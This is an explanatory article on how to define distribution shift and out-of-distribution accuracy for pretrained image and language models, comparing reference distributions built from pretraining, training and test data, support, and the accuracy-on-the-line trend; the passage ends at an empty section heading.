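# How to define distribution shift for pretrained models

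## What is a distribution shift, and what does out-of-distribution accuracy measure?

In machine learning, a distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Such a shift can reduce accuracy, for example when a medical classifier is used at a hospital with a different scanner, or when a recommender system built on users in the United States opens in other countries. Researchers measure the drop by comparing the model's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on data unlike it. This procedure is clear enough for a model trained on a single dataset. But most current image and language models learn first from a very large general collection and then, in some cases, from data for a particular task. For these models, it is much less obvious which data the second test set should differ from.

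### Two accuracies for one classifier

Statistical learning theory treats a dataset as a sample. Each example is a pair (x, y), an input such as an image and a label such as "dog", and the theory assumes that the examples are independent draws from one probability distribution p(x, y). The distribution splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Here p(x) gives the frequency of each input, and p(y | x) gives the probability of each label for that input. Nobody observes p(x, y) directly. In practice it stands for a way of collecting data, including the choice of websites, the search terms, and the instructions given to labelers.

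Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give the usual definition of a shift. Training data come from one distribution and test data from another, and a shift occurs whenever the two differ:

p_train(x, y) ≠ p_test(x, y)

The accuracy of a classifier f on a distribution P, written acc(f; P), is the probability that f(x) = y for a pair (x, y) drawn from P. Accuracy on a test set is usually a good estimate of it. If the true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, so chance does not explain a drop of ten points.

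Defining a shift also requires a reference distribution, which determines whether test data count as in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD). ID accuracy is accuracy on fresh data from the reference distribution. The data have to be fresh because a model can memorise its training examples. OOD accuracy is accuracy on data from some other distribution. When there is one training set and one test set, the reference is clearly the distribution behind the training set. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used this approach in the main experiments of *Accuracy on the Line*, which covered more than 3,000 models. They trained each model on samples from one distribution, then measured ID accuracy on held-out samples from that distribution and OOD accuracy on samples from a second one.

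In an invented example, a classifier starts from random weights and learns to name everyday objects from photographs alone. It then scores 80% on new photographs, which is its ID accuracy, and 45% on sketches of the same kinds of object, which is its OOD accuracy. The drop is 35 points.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) does the same calculation with errors instead. The error on the new distribution equals the error on the training distribution plus a term for the change in distribution, here 55 = 20 + 35. That term can have several causes, which can't be told apart from its size alone. The training data may have included nothing like the sketches, or the sketches' labels may follow a different rule. The classifier may also have relied on a shortcut, such as a typical background, that went with the label only in the photographs.

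### What can change between two distributions

Because p(x, y) has two factors, there are two basic ways for it to change. In covariate shift the inputs change and the labelling rule does not:

p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x), while p_train(y | x) = p_test(y | x)

The step from photographs to sketches is usually taken as a case of this, since a drawing of a dog still deserves the label "dog". In concept shift the rule itself changes:

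p_train(y | x) ≠ p_test(y | x)

A spam filter, an example from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), can face both kinds of shift. There is covariate shift when a new user's email differs from the email used to train the filter. There is also concept shift if the new user wants newsletters that the earlier users marked as spam, because the same messages now need different labels.

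Papers use these terms differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) also applies "concept shift" and "semantic shift" to test data with classes that were absent from training. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text together, defines semantic shift as training and test labels having no class in common. Zhao warns that people often name a shift without checking the part that is supposed to stay fixed. Anyone who calls a change covariate shift is claiming that p(y | x) did not change, and needs separate evidence for that.

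A further distinction concerns which inputs are possible at all. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability:

supp(p) = {x : p(x) > 0}

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) defines two kinds of shift relative to a reference distribution. A shift is in-support if every input from the shifted distribution could also reasonably have come from the reference distribution, and out-of-support if some input could not. For example, if the invented classifier's training photographs included some night scenes and a new batch has far more, the shift is in-support, although accuracy may still fall. The shift to the sketches is out-of-support. The word "reasonably" matters because a photographer could in principle have photographed a drawing, so a strict reading of "non-zero probability" would put almost everything inside the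 support.

Zhao gives a short impossibility proof that shows why support matters. Suppose a set A of inputs has probability zero in training and positive probability in the test, and two labelling rules agree everywhere outside A but give opposite labels inside it. Both rules produce the same training data, so a learner that sees only those data cannot tell them apart, and any prediction it makes in A is wrong under one of them. A classifier trained only on photographs can therefore succeed on sketches only if some assumption connects them, such as that outlines identify objects in both. The alternative is to learn from additional data.

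### The classical bound on the gap

Theory does offer a limit on how far the two accuracies can lie apart. For any classifier f and distributions P and Q, in the form that Miller and colleagues give,

|acc(f; P) − acc(f; Q)| ≤ d(P, Q)

where d is a distance between distributions, such as the total variation distance. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any single event. With that definition the proof takes one step. "The classifier labels this example correctly" is itself an event, with probability acc(f; P) under P and acc(f; Q) under Q, and the difference for one event cannot exceed the largest difference over all events.

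In the invented example, the 35-point drop implies that the total variation distance between photographs and sketches is at least 0.35. The bound is nearly useless for predicting the drop from the distance. Hardly any photograph could pass for a sketch, so the true distance must be close to 1, and a distance of 1 allows a drop of any size.

Ben-David and colleagues worked out a more informative version for problems with two labels. Their first theorem bounds the error on the test distribution by the sum of three terms: the error on the training distribution, a distance between the two input distributions (twice the total variation), and the average difference between the two labelling rules. The last two terms correspond to covariate shift and concept shift. They point out that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and that it includes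 differences that could never cause the kind of classifier in use to make a mistake.

Their second theorem repairs this by looking only at a fixed class H of classifiers:

error(h; Q) ≤ error(h; P) + ½ δ(P, Q) + λ

The term ½ δ(P, Q) is the largest change, from P to Q, in how often any two classifiers in H disagree. If H has limited complexity, unlabelled examples from both distributions are enough to estimate it. The term λ is the lowest combined error that any one classifier in H achieves on the two distributions. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both distributions, and making the inputs look alike does not help. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) likewise concludes that even a distance of zero between the input distributions may not be enough.

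These results assume that the samples are drawn independently, that labels mean the same thing under both distributions, and, for the useful version of the bound, that some classifier does well on both. Most importantly, they assume that P and Q have already been specified. Neither proof depends on how the classifier f was obtained, so the inequalities hold for any choice of P, even one that f was not trained on. The model's training history determines which distribution is the reference, and the photograph classifier was trained on a single dataset.

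### ImageNet and its shifted test sets

Much of the evidence on shift comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images from the web. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, note that the name refers to two datasets. The full collection has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The commonly used version has 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. Researchers report accuracy on the validation images because the organisers never released the official test set's labels.

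Other groups later built test sets that keep some or all of ImageNet's categories but change the images. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. ImageNet-R contains renditions of objects, such as paintings and cartoons, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. Yu and colleagues observe that the ImageNet variants have no training data of their own, and that people mostly use them to test ready-made models trained on ImageNet. ImageNet is thus the reference distribution by custom, and accuracy on its validation images counts as ID accuracy.

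Measured accuracies are far more regular than the classical bound requires. Miller and colleagues tested 219 ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2 and plotted each model's accuracy there against its accuracy on ImageNet. After a standard rescaling of the axes, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.996) below the diagonal of equal accuracy. The bound would have allowed them to fall anywhere in a wide band around the diagonal.

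To explain such lines, Miller and colleagues use a simple model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud and the shift moves the clouds partly in a random direction. They prove that linear classifiers then fall close to a line if they are independent of the direction of the shift. A classifier trained only on the original data meets that condition. They add that pretraining data might contain information about the shift, in which case the condition can fail and a model can end up above the line.

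### Pretraining

Pretraining means training a model on a large, general dataset before applying it to a specific task. There are three common ways to use a pretrained model. Fine-tuning continues training on the task's training data and adjusts all or most of the weights. Linear probing keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains only a linear classifier that takes the network's output as features. Zero-shot use involves no task training data.

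CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made zero-shot use common for images. It was trained on images paired with text from the web, so a user can describe each class in words and the model picks the description that best fits an image. Miller and colleagues built classifiers this way from two CLIP models, using descriptions of the classes to set the weights of the last layer. An ordinary ImageNet classifier can also be used zero-shot on another dataset if ImageNet contains that dataset's classes. ImageNet is then the pretraining data, although it was the training data in the ImageNet-V2 experiments.

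Zero-shot use also helps to show why accuracy drops under distribution shift. CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2 is a later reproduction of it. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on both without training them on CIFAR-10, so neither dataset had the advantage of being the training set. The classifiers were still somewhat less accurate on CIFAR-10.2, but the gap was smaller than for models trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers conclude that the usual drop comes partly from a bias towards the training data and partly from CIFAR-10.2 being harder for current methods, though people do about equally well on both. Even in this fairly clean case, OOD accuracy therefore depends on both how unfamiliar the data is and how difficult it is.

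The same experiments show that the term "in-distribution" is less clear for pretrained models. Miller and colleagues still call accuracy on CIFAR-10 "ID" when a model was trained first on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10, though they acknowledge that the additional data change the term's meaning. For a zero-shot model, "ID" refers to a distribution that supplied no training data. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that anyone who starts from a pretrained model also brings in its entire pretraining dataset, so it is hard to be sure that a supposedly new task is new to the model.

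Definitions of distribution shift have mostly stayed the same. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large pretrained models, still defines it as p_train ≠ p_test, and *OODBench* also contrasts training and test distributions. The formula alone does not specify whether p_train refers to the task data, the pretraining data or both.

In their March 2024 survey, Yu and colleagues ask how to define distribution shift for a strong pretrained model, and they call designing a better evaluation a fundamental open problem. They write that some of the test data may have appeared in pretraining, or that the test inputs may closely resemble the pretraining data as a whole. A drop in accuracy may then reflect the shift between the test data and the combined training and pretraining data, rather than the shift between the training and test data.

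## Between which datasets should the shift be defined once a model is pretrained?

When a model learns from one training set, shift can occur only between that set and the test data. Pretraining adds a third dataset, so shift can be defined between more pairs. Yu and colleagues describe one possible combination, and language model researchers had listed most of the others two years earlier.

### Three distributions and five places for a shift

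Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, give each stage of a model's history its own distribution over inputs and labels:

p_pre(x, y) for pretraining, p_train(x, y) for training, p_test(x, y) for testing

The scheme also covers models that skip a stage. A model trained from scratch has an empty pretraining set, and a language model that works from a prompt alone has an empty training set. Prompts that contain a few solved examples are harder to classify. Hupkes and colleagues don't count the examples as training data because the model's weights stay the same, while Zhao likens them to a tiny dataset from the target task.

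The locus of a shift is the pair of distributions between which a study looks for a difference. The taxonomy has five loci:

- Train-test: a model learns from one dataset, and the test data differ from it.
- Finetune train-test: the comparison is the same, but the model has already gone through pretraining.
- Pretrain-train: the training data differ from the pretraining data, and the test data match the training data.
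- Pretrain-test: the test data differ from the pretraining data. The model has had no further training, or has had it only on data like the pretraining data.
- Multiple: the training data differ from the pretraining data, and the test data differ from the training data.

The locus of the shift determines which part of the process a result is about. A train-test study can assess one finished model or the procedure that produced it. A pretrain-train study assesses the pretraining procedure by testing whether the resulting weights are a good starting point for other tasks. Only studies with multiple loci examine every stage. A finetune train-test study defines the shift without the pretraining data, even if those data contribute a lot to the score.

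In the multiple locus, the pretraining data differ from the training data, and the training data differ from the test data. The test data may still resemble the pretraining data, as when a model learns from sketches, then from photographs, and is then tested on sketches. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but they do not put such experiments in a separate category because they consider them very uncommon. Their example is a test for catastrophic forgetting, in which a researcher checks whether fine-tuning has destroyed something the model had learned before. Such experiments seem more common than that for models pretrained on the web, because a researcher may run one unintentionally if the crawl already contains the kind of data that the test holds out.

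### What 619 experiments compared

Hupkes and colleagues applied their scheme to 449 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research. They chose papers with some form of "generalisation" or "generalise" in the title or abstract, and classified the 619 experiments in them. Most experiments had a train-test or finetune train-test locus. Far fewer looked at shifts from pretraining data, and few covered more than one stage. Pretrain-test and multiple-locus studies were the rarest kinds but became more common over the last five years of the review.

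The reviewers also recorded the basis for each study's claim that its data had shifted. They called a shift "assumed" when a paper claimed to test generalisation but did not consider how its test data related to the model's training data. They describe three ways this happens. Some researchers rely on general knowledge of language to make the difference plausible. Others have no access to the training data, as with BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models whose training sets are often private. A third group has the data but publishes no extensive analysis of it. The reviewers' examples are the papers that introduced GPT-3 and PaLM, large language models from OpenAI and Google.

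The share of assumed shifts rose over those five years, and most of them occurred in pretrain-test studies. Hupkes and colleagues call this trend a move in the wrong direction and suspect that its main cause is the growing use of very large general corpora, many of them private. A study that fine-tunes a model can examine a shift within its own task data without looking at the pretraining corpus, but a study that tests the pretrained model directly can only compare its test data with that corpus.

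This is good evidence about habits in one field up to 2022, but it has some limits. A keyword search misses papers that use other terms, and the reviewers say that cross-lingual studies often use "transfer" instead. The label "assumed" also describes only what the researchers checked. The test data in such a study may well differ from the pretraining data, but a reader cannot tell from the paper.

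### Four candidate reference distributions

A hypothetical classifier is pretrained on 400 million web images, 2% of which are sketches. It is then fine-tuned on 1 million labelled photographs of everyday objects and tested on sketches of those objects. Whether the test is out-of-distribution depends on which training data it is compared with.

The oldest convention defines shift relative to the training data alone, so the sketches are OOD. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) followed it in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, a benchmark of seven language datasets. They created each shift by splitting a dataset by its metadata or by pairing it with a similar dataset. For example, they trained a classifier on short film reviews by experts and tested it on long reviews by the public. They trained another on reviews of one type of restaurant and tested it on reviews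 of another, using American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants. They tested thirteen models, from simple word counts to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models pretrained on large text collections.

An older recurrent network that scored how similar two sentences are lost more than 35% of its performance on the shifted data, while RoBERTa improved slightly on the same task. BERT was trained on telephone transcripts to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 81.4% on new telephone transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

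Here pretraining is a property of the model, like its size. The advantages are that every model takes the same ID and OOD tests and anyone with the task data can inspect the shift. The results also show which model will hold up best after training on these examples if users send something different. For someone choosing a model, it may not matter whether the robustness comes from a better learning method or from pretraining on many letters.

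Pretraining data matter a great deal for explaining the result. RoBERTa was more robust than BERT Large, and one of the largest differences between them is that RoBERTa was pretrained on more data. The benchmark does not measure whether those data included film reviews or letters. Many of the older models also started from pretrained word vectors such as GloVe, which came from roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), against about 3 billion for BERT. Hendrycks and colleagues use these figures to argue that the quantity of data cannot be the whole explanation. The figures also show that even these baselines had learned from far more than the training data that defined "in-distribution".

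A second option is to count everything the model has learned from, which is the comparison that Yu and colleagues describe. The argument for it is simple. The invented classifier has seen 8 million sketches, eight times the number of photographs in its training set, so it is odd to call sketches unfamiliar because the last stage of training used photographs. Zhao writes the pretraining part of such a reference as a mixture of sources,

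P_pre = Σ α_j P_j

where α_j is the weight of source j, and warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. Neither work gives a rule for weighting the training data against the pretraining data.

The third option compares the test data with the pretraining data alone, which is the only comparison left for zero-shot use. It also tests what a general model can do with inputs that its pretraining did not include. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) takes this route. Because truly OOD data are hard to define for a language model with massive pretraining, the paper uses a small setting instead. It trains a language model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-4, and then introduces typos into a chosen percentage of the words in the model's inputs. Each altered word gets one typo and keeps its length. The model reads text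 character by character, so a typo cannot also change how the text is divided into units. The researchers expect the original stories to contain no typos, which would make the altered words new to the model. This expectation is well grounded, but it is not based on a count.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, keep the stages apart. Their term "foundation model" means a model trained on broad data for many uses. Such a model may go through pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses, then further training on people's preferences between responses, and perhaps fine-tuning for a particular task. Each stage k has its own distribution D(k). An input is OOD with respect to stage k if it is unlikely under D(k) in some specified sense, for instance if

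p_D(k)(x) < τ_k

for a chosen threshold τ_k, or if x lies outside an estimate of the support. It is OOD for the foundation model as a whole if it is OOD with respect to some stage that is "operationally relevant to the task".

Defining the shift separately for each dataset makes failures easier to diagnose. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding instruction in an unusual format, which may be ordinary for the pretraining data but strange for the instruction data. If the model fails, it has failed to follow the instruction but may still have the knowledge, so the remedy differs from the one for missing knowledge. In the invented case, the sketches are both in-distribution for pretraining and out-of-distribution for training.

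The paper also defines observability. A stage's distribution is fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset, and unobservable if there is no sample at all. Pretraining distributions often fall in the last two groups, especially for proprietary models. This position paper argues mainly for systems that can look things up, use tools and check their own output. The definitions support that argument, but they are not tested experimentally to see whether they sort inputs usefully.

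The definition also leaves the user to decide what counts as "unlikely" and "operationally relevant". A threshold on probability can miss inputs that are clearly unusual. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. A test that flags only low-probability sequences would pass 100 heads as normal, though anyone who saw them would suspect a different coin. Relevance matters because almost any input is unusual for some training stage, since a plain web page looks nothing like an instruction paired with a response. Most cases therefore depend on the relevance condition, but the definition gives no test for it.

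### Pretraining data without the task's labels

Distribution shift is defined over p(x, y), which includes labels. The 1 million photographs have labels such as "dog" and "chair", but the web images have only captions or no text at all. A picture of a dog might have the caption "my best friend at the beach", and someone would have to invent a rule for turning that caption into a label.

The mismatch is larger for text. In language modelling, the label for a passage is the next word, so the possible labels are the whole vocabulary. In part-of-speech tagging, the labels are categories such as noun and verb. Hupkes and colleagues treat this as an extreme case of concept shift, which they call label shift. Because the two tasks have no labels in common, it makes little sense to ask whether p(y | x) is equal under the two distributions, and the distinction between covariate shift and concept shift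 no longer applies.

The lack of a shared set of labels affects the combined reference, which pools pretraining and training data, the most. Inputs from the two datasets can be pooled without labels, but pooling input-label pairs requires a single set of labels. The bounds of Ben-David and colleagues have the same problem, because their first term is the classifier's error on the reference distribution, and a classifier of everyday objects has no defined error on unlabelled images.

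Comparisons of pretraining and test data are also usually limited to inputs. Prompting partly removes this limit for language models. If a researcher rewrites a task as text to complete, the answer becomes a continuation like any other. Hupkes and colleagues note that this turns a change of task into a shift that a model can handle without fine-tuning. The pretraining and test labels are then of the same kind, but estimating p(y | x) in the pretraining corpus would require the same prompt to occur there many times, and most longer prompts probably never occur there.

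The stage-by-stage definition avoids the problem by comparing only the inputs x, so it misses changes in how inputs map to labels. Hupkes and colleagues point out that "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. Suppose a sentiment classifier is trained on software reviews and tested on mascara reviews. The phrase is common in both the pretraining and training data, so it counts as in-distribution at every stage, but the classifier still gets it wrong. Only the train-test comparison can detect that the phrase's label has changed, because both datasets have labels from the same set.

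### How much weight should the pretraining data get?

The first three options are closer to one another than they look. For inputs, all of them fit one formula:

P_α = α · P_pre + (1 − α) · P_train

The weight α ranges from 0, which gives the train-test comparison, to 1, which gives the pretrain-test comparison. Values in between give a combined reference. The definition of a shift does not determine which value to use.

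The invented classifier shows how much depends on it. Suppose that the test sketches are distributed like the sketches in the pretraining data, that the training photographs include no sketches, and that nothing else in the pretraining data could pass for one. Sketches then make up a share 0.02α of the reference and all of the test set. At any given sketch, the test distribution is denser than the reference by a factor of

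1 / (0.02α) = 50 / α

Weighting by the number of images gives α = 400/401.

| Weight α on pretraining data | Sketches in the reference | Density in the test set relative to the reference | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pretraining data only) | 2% | 50 times | 0.98 |
| 400/401 (by number of images) | about 2% | about 50 times | about 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 500 times | 0.998 |
| 0 (training data only) | none | infinite | 1 |

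The size of the shift depends on the measure as well as the weight. It can be any factor from 50 upwards when measured by density, but it is nearly the same for all four references when measured by total variation, which is 1 − 0.02α here.

The density ratio's instability matters because the ratio has practical uses. A set of predicted labels can come with a guarantee that it contains the right one at a chosen rate, and Zhao describes how the ratio can be used to extend that guarantee from one distribution to another under covariate shift. Estimating the ratio is already hard for images and text, and here its true value also depends on a weight that someone has to choose.

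We could set α by counting images or, almost as naturally, by counting each time an image is shown, since training usually passes over small datasets many times. If the classifier saw each web image once and each photograph 30 times, α would be 400/430 and the density ratio would rise from 50 to about 54. To bring α down to 0.1, each photograph would have to carry the weight of 3,600 web images. That weight could be defensible, because the classifier sees the photographs last, with labels, and learns from them the task it will perform.

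But a mixture can't represent which dataset the model was trained on last. Training on photographs and then on web images would give the same P_α as the reverse order, but a different model. The influence of each stage also differs between linear probing and fine-tuning. If α were set to match that influence, a linear probe and a fine-tuned model built from the same data would have different reference distributions, and their ID accuracies would no longer be comparable.

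The weight even determines whether accuracy drops. Suppose someone labels a sample of the web images, and the classifier scores 80% on new photographs, 60% on the web images, which are messier, and 65% on the test sketches. With α = 0.1, ID accuracy is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 80 = 78%, and accuracy on the sketches is 13 points lower. With weights by number of images, the same model with the same predictions has an ID accuracy of about 60%, and its accuracy on the sketches is 5 points higher. Different choices of ID test set can similarly lead to contradictory published robustness rankings.

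The clearest advantage of stage-by-stage comparison is that it needs no α. Some of the difficulty returns, however, when a user has to combine the results from each stage. If the sketches are familiar from pretraining but not from training, and accuracy is 65%, the definition does not specify how much of the shortfall each stage explains.

### The support of a web crawl

Using support to define the shift seems to avoid the weighting problem. The support of P_α is every input that could have appeared in either dataset, and it is the same for any α strictly between 0 and 1. A researcher could therefore ignore the weight and check only whether the test inputs fall inside the support.

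A large crawl nearly always contains some images of the kind being tested. Even if sketches made up one image in 100,000, the invented collection would contain 4,000 of them. By this standard the invented test is in-support, and so is a test on almost any kind of picture that people put on the web, which leaves very few tests that count as "out-of-distribution".

Finding no example in the corpus does not settle the matter either, because the corpus is a sample, and an input can be missing from a sample and still have positive probability. If a certain kind of image appears zero times in 400 million independent draws, its true frequency could still be as high as about one in 130 million, at the 95% confidence level. At that frequency, a crawl ten times as large would be expected to contain about 30 such images. Claims about support therefore concern a collection process that nobody can observe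 in full. The model learned from the sample, and counting how often an input appears there is more informative than checking only whether it appears.

*OODBench*, for example, argues that samples outside the support of the training data stay OOD however large the model becomes, because their status depends on the data, not the model's capacity. It defines the support over images and texts jointly, which helps because a common image and a common sentence can form a rare pair. The argument is valid for samples that actually lie outside the support.

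The benchmark's scores give some reason to doubt that all of its samples are unlike anything the models saw in pretraining. On 2,436 examples that it labels OOD-H, one of ten leading models was right only 34.56% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. A model that had learned nothing relevant to an input would be expected to guess. A score so far below chance suggests that something the model had learned led it to wrong answers, which is a different problem from never having seen such inputs.

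The train-test comparison largely avoids this difficulty, because a single training set is small enough to inspect and often narrow by design. *At the Edge of Understanding* avoids it by controlling the corpus, but it studies only a small character-level model trained on children's stories. Stage-by-stage comparison has the same problem at the pretraining stage but not at the later ones.

### What counts as already seen?

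Whichever datasets a researcher compares, the result depends on the level at which they count a match. Suppose that a test image is a sketch of a violin, and that the invented pretraining data contain 40,000 pictures of violins, of which 2%, or 800, are sketches. A search for the test image could then return any of these:

- the same file: none
- near-duplicates, such as a cropped or recoloured copy: perhaps three
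- the combination, sketches of violins: 800
- the class, pictures of violins in any style: 40,000
- the domain, sketches of anything: 8 million

The image is new at the first level and familiar at the last. Each count suits a different question. The number of copies matters if the concern is memorisation. The number of combinations matters if the concern is whether a model can combine two things it learned separately. The 800 sketches of violins would invalidate that test, even though the file itself is new.

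ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects, shows how a guarantee at one level can leave the others open. Its photographs were newly taken, with varied rotations, viewpoints and backgrounds, so no existing model could have trained on them. Models pretrained on ImageNet did much worse on it, and Yu and colleagues count this as successful prevention of data leakage. Although the image files were new, their classes overlap with ImageNet's. The guarantee was also not permanent, since Yu and colleagues add that other datasets may come to contain similar images and that ObjectNet's own images may end up in later pretraining collections.

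Class is the strictest of the common criteria. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) defines OOD data for a particular network, strictly, as data that belong to none of the classes used in training. A picture of a dinosaur is OOD in this sense for a classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The criterion depends on a fixed list of classes, which a zero-shot model such as CLIP doesn't have. A language model that generates free text has no classes in the ordinary sense.

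"Domain" is a looser term, which Hupkes and colleagues concede has no precise definition and use for collections of text that differ in topic or style. *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples* (2023) surveyed how recent papers use "out-of-domain" and "out-of-distribution" and found that both terms covered a variety of set-ups. It then used them interchangeably because a formal distinction was beyond its scope. This is understandable, but it obscures the level at which the shift is defined, since two samples from one domain can have different distributions, for example if one has far more violins.

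Hupkes and colleagues have a formal device that makes the choice explicit. They imagine a base distribution over all the data in an experiment, p(x, y, τ), where τ is a property of interest such as the length of a sentence, the date of a text or the presence of a certain construction. A rule f then assigns examples to each stage by their value of τ:

p_train(x, y) = p_base(x, y | f_train(τ) = true)

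Pretraining and test data have rules of the same form. Saying that the sketches are out-of-distribution is incomplete without specifying τ. If τ is style, the training photographs and test sketches do not overlap, but the pretraining data overlap with both. If τ is the object shown, all three overlap.

A researcher's control over the shift depends on where the data comes from. With synthetic data, they set both the base distribution and the rule for deriving the two datasets from it. When they split a natural corpus, they set only the rule, and when they use two existing corpora, they set neither. A model pretrained on a web crawl falls into the last case, however the test set is built. Invented words, long a standard way to test whether people have learned a rule of grammar, are also less reliable for such a model. Hupkes and colleagues note that without access to the pretraining data, it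 is hard to determine whether a supposedly new word is new to the model.

The same question arises in the typo experiment. The altered words are new, but the characters that spell them are familiar, and so is most of each story. This is enough novelty to study how a model reacts to misspelling, but not to claim that the inputs as a whole are unlike anything in training.

### Replacing the term

Because "out-of-distribution" (OOD) has so many meanings, it would be reasonable to stop using the term for pretrained models. The closest proposal to this comes from research on detecting inputs for which a model's output is unsafe to use. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that OOD is ambiguous even for ordinary image classifiers. If someone keeps adding noise to a picture, there is no clear point at which it leaves the distribution, and a badly corrupted image may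 no longer match its label. The paper contrasts OOD with "out-of-model-scope", which depends on what a particular model can handle and not on where the data came from.

This definition is an improvement for safety monitors, which should catch errors on familiar inputs and have no reason to block correct answers on unfamiliar ones. It also works without access to the pretraining data. But it cannot replace OOD in "OOD accuracy". If the scope is the set of inputs that the model gets right, every model has zero accuracy outside its scope by definition. Measuring how well a model handles unfamiliar inputs requires a definition of "unfamiliar" that doesn't depend on whether the model answers correctly.

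Wang and colleagues come close to the same problem from the opposite direction. Their list of OOD phenomena includes "capability" failures, such as failing to multiply very long numbers exactly. Such a failure may come from a limit on what the network can compute, and training on more examples of the same kind may not fix it. Calling it OOD makes the term mean little more than "difficult".

*Safeguarding Large Language Models* considers it very difficult, if not impossible, to define OOD for a large language model in general, but more feasible once the model has a specific job. For an assistant that handles bank enquiries, a request for a poem is irrelevant to the main task and can be defined as OOD on that basis, even if the pretraining data contain many poems. This is in effect the train-test comparison with a description of normal use in place of the training set. The definition suits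 a company that has to decide which requests to accept, but it doesn't help someone find out whether the model can write a kind of poem that was absent from its pretraining data.

A less drastic remedy is to keep the term but always state which distribution it is relative to. Wang and colleagues call for benchmarks that label each input by the distribution it violates. Given the levels of overlap, the label could also name the property on which the input differs. The invented test would then be OOD by style relative to the training photographs, but in-distribution by style relative to the pretraining images. With open data, a researcher could check both labels. For most proprietary models, a researcher could check only the first, and only if the developer or the user discloses the training data.

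## How does the choice of in-distribution test set change a robustness result?

A more accurate classifier usually does better on shifted data too, so OOD accuracy alone is a poor measure of robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two models. The first scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues measure how far a model's OOD accuracy exceeds the level expected from its ID accuracy. That expected level depends on which test set is used to measure ID accuracy, and a pretrained model has more than one candidate.

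### The trend between ID and OOD accuracy

It is possible to say what OOD accuracy to expect because of the regular trend that Miller and colleagues documented. Accuracies stop at 0% and 100%, so a straight line through raw percentages can hold only over a limited range. Researchers therefore stretch both axes first, often with the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of being right:

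logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

An accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0, 75% has 1.10 and 90% has 2.20, so going from 75% to 90% counts as much as going from 50% to 75%. The inverse function, expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns a logit back into an accuracy. On this scale the trend is a straight line with slope w and intercept b:

logit(OOD accuracy) ≈ w · logit(ID accuracy) + b

Miller and colleagues drew their plots on the probit scale, which uses the normal curve instead of the odds, and report that either scale makes the trends much more precise. In their main summary, the line accounts for more than 97% of the variation (R² above 0.97) for eight of ten pairs of datasets. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early, or cutting the CIFAR-10 training set to as little as 1% of its images moved the network along the line, not off it.

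Pretraining on data from a different distribution can change the line that relates in-distribution accuracy to OOD accuracy. iWildCam is a collection of animal photographs from automatic cameras, and its OOD test uses cameras at locations absent from training. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on iWildCam follow a different line from networks trained on iWildCam alone. On satellite images and the CIFAR-10 reproductions, the same kind of pretraining raised both accuracies but left the models on the original line. Miller and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that pretraining on ImageNet helps a network handle varied viewpoints, which is useful for new cameras but not for satellite images, which are always taken from directly above. On iWildCam, weight decay, a penalty on large weights during fine-tuning, also affected the relationship.

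For some shifts, ID and OOD accuracy have no usable linear relationship. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the slope can turn negative when many training labels are wrong, although the usual positive trend persisted when training stopped before the model had fitted the wrong labels.

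Two papers from 2025 question what the line means where it exists. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the line can result from pooling dissimilar OOD examples, and finds coherent subsets of common benchmarks in which it does not hold. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen and three co-authors, 2025) argues that many OOD test sets lack the shifts that would lower the accuracy of models that rely on shortcuts. The line can still serve as a baseline for average accuracy on a given test set, but a model on the line may still depend on shortcuts.

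### From the line to a robustness score

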